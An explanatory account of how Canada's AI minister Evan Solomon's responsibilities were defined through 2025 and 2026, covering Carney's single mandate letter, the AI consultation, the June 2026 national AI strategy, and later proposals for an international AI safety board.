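The orders in council did not say what Solomon should do about AI. In Canada, a mandate letter usually does that. Trudeau had published a separate letter for each minister since 2015, so Florian Martin-Bariteau and others expected one for Solomon. On 21 May 2025, eight days after the swearing-in, Carney instead published a single letter to all his ministers.

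### One letter for the whole ministry

In the letter, which the Office of the Prime Minister (2025) released, Carney mentioned AI twice, both times before his list of priorities. He wrote that large infrastructure projects and "the transformative nature of artificial intelligence" would open new careers for millions of Canadians, if they could get the right training in time. He also wrote that the government had to become much more productive "by deploying AI at scale".

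Neither sentence assigned Solomon a task. Training was mostly the responsibility of Patty Hajdu, the minister of jobs, and the government's own use of AI was the responsibility of the Treasury Board and Joël Lightbound. The remark about deploying AI still pleased some people in the technology industry. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, replied "well said", according to BetaKit's *Prime Minister Mark Carney’s mandate letter calls for government to deploy AI*. BetaKit also noted that Carney had not explained how he expected AI to change government work.

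The seven priorities were relations with the United States and other partners, a single national economy, the cost of living, housing, security, immigration and talent, and cheaper government. None mentioned AI. Like most ministers, Solomon could have claimed a role in several of them, for example by recruiting researchers or helping departments save money.

Near the end of the mandate letter, Carney told ministers to work out how they could contribute, and said that over the coming weeks he would look to each of them for "key goals and measures of success". Solomon therefore had to propose the standards by which Carney would judge him.

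Allen Sutherland, a Privy Council Office official until June 2025 who had helped with the letter, wrote in Policy Options that ministers had "returned with their proposals". The government does not appear to have published Solomon's proposals. The Hill Times' *Carney benches Trudeau’s ‘Hallmark card’ mandate letter format* had predicted that the replies would probably stay private, and in October 2026 the prime minister's website still listed only one mandate letter. Solomon may have precise goals, with numbers and dates, but the public cannot check them.

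### The argument over the single letter

Mandate letters were confidential until 2015, when Trudeau published 35 of them. The Hill Times counted 289 commitments in those letters. Sutherland, who took Trudeau through each letter in a two-hour briefing, recalled that the number of commitments later reached about 800. He wrote that every minister needed some explicit commitments, if only "to justify their inclusion in the ministry".

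Under that system, Solomon would almost certainly have received a long list, probably copied from the Liberal platform. The list might have been a poor guide to what mattered, but it would have shown whether Carney wanted him to work on the tax credit for AI adoption or on the Office of Digital Transformation.

Several veterans of earlier governments preferred Carney's approach. Mel Cappe, a former head of the federal public service, told The Hill Times that Trudeau had turned a private statement of priorities into "a communications device". He said that one finance minister's letter had contained about 150 priorities, which amounts to having none. He may have exaggerated, since The Hill Times found 51 in Chrystia Freeland's 2021 letter. Cappe also thought a prime minister needed a private document for holding ministers to account, because it is hard to tell a minister "you're out of line"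 in public.

Senator Percy Downe, a former chief of staff to Jean Chrétien, liked the freedom a short letter gave ministers. He said the government would slow down if they had to run every decision through the Prime Minister's Office. Sutherland expected public servants to benefit too, since they could suggest the best way to reach a goal instead of carrying out an election promise word for word.

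Scott Reid, Paul Martin's former communications director, worried that a single letter could have the opposite effect, leading people to conclude that Carney was the only minister who counted.

The public also lost a way to check on ministers. Trudeau's government publicly tracked its commitments and reported that it had met 219 of the 289 from 2015, made progress on 65 and dropped five. These self-assessments were probably generous, but anyone could compare them with the original mandate letters, which isn't possible for Solomon.

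The trade-off between a minister's freedom and public clarity about the job depends on the post. Statutes, a department and a long line of predecessors help define a finance or health minister's job, even if the prime minister writes nothing down. Solomon had none of these for AI, so freedom to set his own goals mattered more to him than to most ministers, and the lack of a public mandate letter left outsiders knowing less about his job than about almost any other in cabinet.

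### A throne speech without AI

Cappe argued that the public could still hold the government to account through the Speech from the Throne, where Carney had told reporters to look for his priorities. The government writes the speech, and King Charles III read it in Ottawa on 27 May 2025.

*The Speech from the Throne* (The Royal Family, 2025) does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a promise to balance the operating budget within three years, partly by "deploying technology to improve public sector productivity". It also includes an ambition to make Canada the world's leading hub for science and innovation, but gives no details. Two weeks after creating the post, Carney had still not publicly assigned it a task.

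### Solomon describes his own job

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June, at a conference in Ottawa that the think tank Canada 2020 had organised. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, he set out four priorities:

- scaling up Canada's AI industry;
- getting more people and businesses to use AI;
- making sure Canadians could trust it;
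- keeping Canadian control over it, or "sovereignty".

Solomon himself gave the first public description of the AI minister's job. Most of it was not new. The platform had already promised help for AI companies and for businesses that adopted AI, and Carney had often talked about sovereignty. Solomon's contribution was to choose four themes and present them as a program.

He seems to have had more influence on regulation, which had hardly come up in the campaign. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He did not want to put a saddle on "the bucking bronco called AI innovation", he said, but to make sure that "the horse doesn't kick people in the face". His main reason was that Canada would be wasting its time regulating alone, since the United States and China had no interest in accepting constraints. Rules would come in steps, beginning with privacy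 and data.

The minister first said in June that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it. Later that month he told BetaKit that the government would not revive the act, although it might reuse parts of it in a new framework. He described the rules he wanted as "light, tight, right", a phrase BetaKit used in the title of an article.

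In the same interview, Solomon said that the framework would cover copyright once the courts had decided some current cases, and that he was working on ways to keep quantum computing companies in Canada. Copyright was partly the heritage minister's responsibility, and no minister's title mentioned quantum computing. Because so little about his job was in writing, Solomon could widen it somewhat through what he said in public.

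Solomon's duties were unclear enough that a Toronto Life journalist asked ChatGPT what they were. ChatGPT's answer was that he was responsible for digitizing government and encouraging companies to adopt AI, which Solomon called "partly right". In Toronto Life's *I was such a nerd*, he said he had to develop a sovereign AI strategy and make sure that AI did more good than harm. He added that Carney had created the post because he believed AI was as transformative as the printing press. This explanation is second-hand, but more direct than the one Carney gave on the day of the appointment.

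In July Solomon told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that Canada was a leader in AI research but was "lagging on adoption". He suspected that many business owners had not seen enough evidence that AI would help them. The national strategy was his main project from then on.

### Thirty days of consultation

Solomon was scornful of consultations in his June speech, promising not to go into "a little black box", consult 5,000 people and come out with a purely Canadian set of rules, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. In late September he announced a consultation, which drew more than 10,000 submissions.

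The consultation included a task force of 28 experts, who were to make "bold and practical recommendations", and a call for public submissions, open until 31 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada received more than 11,000 submissions, the most in its history. The department also planned to hear from provinces, Indigenous organisations and privacy and human rights groups in early November.

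The new consultation improved on the Trudeau government's consultations on Bill C-27 in at least one respect, because anyone could make a submission. Andrew Clement, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had found that the government met 216 businesses and industry groups but only nine civil society groups during those earlier consultations. Critics still objected to the new consultation's questions and thirty-day limit. Geist (2025) pointed out that a House of Commons committee studying AI and the creative industries at the same time had heard from a broader range of people, despite its narrower subject.

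The consultation probably did not change the minister's aims. Officials were still reading the submissions when ISED prepared a briefing for Solomon's scheduled appearance before the Commons committee on science and research on 3 December 2025. The briefing listed the government's aims as building sovereign AI infrastructure, scaling up Canadian "champions", speeding up adoption and promoting trust. These were the four priorities from his June speech in a different order. The main difference was that "trust" now referred specifically to protecting people's privacy and data.

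By the end of 2025, the department was working from a list that Solomon had announced within a month of taking office. This is good evidence that he shaped his own mandate, at least in broad outline.

The minister had less control over the timetable. The December briefing gave two timelines for the strategy, "over the coming months" in one passage and by the end of 2025 in another. The government missed the end-of-2025 date, releasing the main findings of the consultation in February 2026 and the strategy four months later.

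### The strategy of June 2026

Prime Minister Carney launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026 at Toronto General Hospital, with Solomon in attendance. Solomon highlighted the launch at an event in Montreal the next day, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

The strategy added numerical targets to the government's aims: $200 billion in extra economic growth, 250,000 AI-related jobs within five years, and a rise in the share of businesses using AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). These are the closest public equivalent to the measures of success that Carney had asked ministers for a year earlier. It is hard to judge Solomon by them, though, because at least one more federal election will take place before 2034 and business adoption depends on much more than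 one minister.

Solomon signed the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, but the document assigns nothing to the AI minister by title. Nearly every commitment begins with "Canada will". Where the text does name an organisation, it is usually one that Solomon doesn't control:

- The Business Development Bank of Canada runs a $500 million program that helps smaller companies to finance AI tools.
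- The Department of Finance is to look for ways to encourage people to reinvest their gains from technology companies in new AI start-ups.
- The Office of Digital Transformation is to speed up the purchase of AI for the public service.
- The regional development agencies get $500 million for AI adoption and commercialization. Solomon is responsible only for FedDev Ontario.

The strategy also adds $700 million to the Compute Access Fund, over which Joly has legal authority. The copyright notice in the PDF edition, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), doesn't mention Solomon either. It names the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, probably because someone reused a template from before Carney dropped that title in May 2025.

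Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, called the strategy light on timelines and details. Conservatives and independent experts found its 50 pages "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Most of its actions have no deadline or named minister, so it explains the government's goals much more clearly than Solomon's responsibilities.

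The strategy confirms that adoption had become the centre of the minister's job. The government cited a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of companies not using AI did not see how it would benefit their products or services. Solomon had suggested much the same thing in July 2025. Carney launched the strategy and gave it his authority, but Solomon had been repeating its diagnosis and main themes for a year.

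New legislation then widened the minister's job faster than the strategy did. Solomon's privacy bill was one of several bills on digital subjects that summer, including one on social media. In *Minister Evan Solomon on Canada’s AI strategy, sovereignty, and social media*, Soltys (2026) wrote that almost all of this was within Solomon's purview "in some way", and thought only the prime minister had a tougher job.

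### Safety becomes part of the job

In his first speech, Solomon wanted fewer warnings about AI. A year later, the strategy put protecting Canadians first among its six "pillars". It promised the Canadian AI Safety Institute $50 million, equal to the institute's original budget, to track new risks and evaluate AI models openly. It also promised a certification program to help people recognise trustworthy AI products.

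Most of that pillar, however, dealt with privacy, deepfakes, children and online harms. It gave less attention to the dangers of very advanced AI systems, which it addressed mainly by promising to work with leading AI companies and other countries against threats to cybersecurity and national security. Ha (2026) noted this gap in the headline *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. Solomon's job now included safety, but mostly as consumer protection and a way to persuade people to use AI.

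That changed in September 2026, after warnings about AI's risks to humans caused alarm around the world. In mid-September, Carney said it would make sense to have a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board brings together finance officials and regulators to watch for dangers to the world's financial system.

Solomon took up the idea within days. He spoke to ministers from other G20 countries about AI safety on 18 September, and on 22 September he discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate AI models before companies released them, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon called safety a key priority of the government. The following day he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, *AI minister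 says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

Unlike in 2025, events first made the subject urgent, then Carney proposed an answer, and Solomon took it to other governments. Testing models before release would be a real constraint on AI companies, and Solomon had said in June 2025 that such constraints did not work internationally. He had also said that Canada should not regulate alone, and a G7 board fits that position quite well. It would not solve the whole problem he had described, because the G7 includes the United States but not China. The board was still only a proposal when he discussed it.

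On 2 October Carney set up a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the strategy, including how to make AI safer. Its 13 members include Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded the safety organisation LawZero, and Patrick Pichette, the head of Digital Transformation Canada. The council's small support team is in the Privy Council Office rather than at ISED. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes only Carney. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for policy and for carrying it out, so Solomon still has to answer for the AI strategy even though Carney has his own advisers on how to change it.
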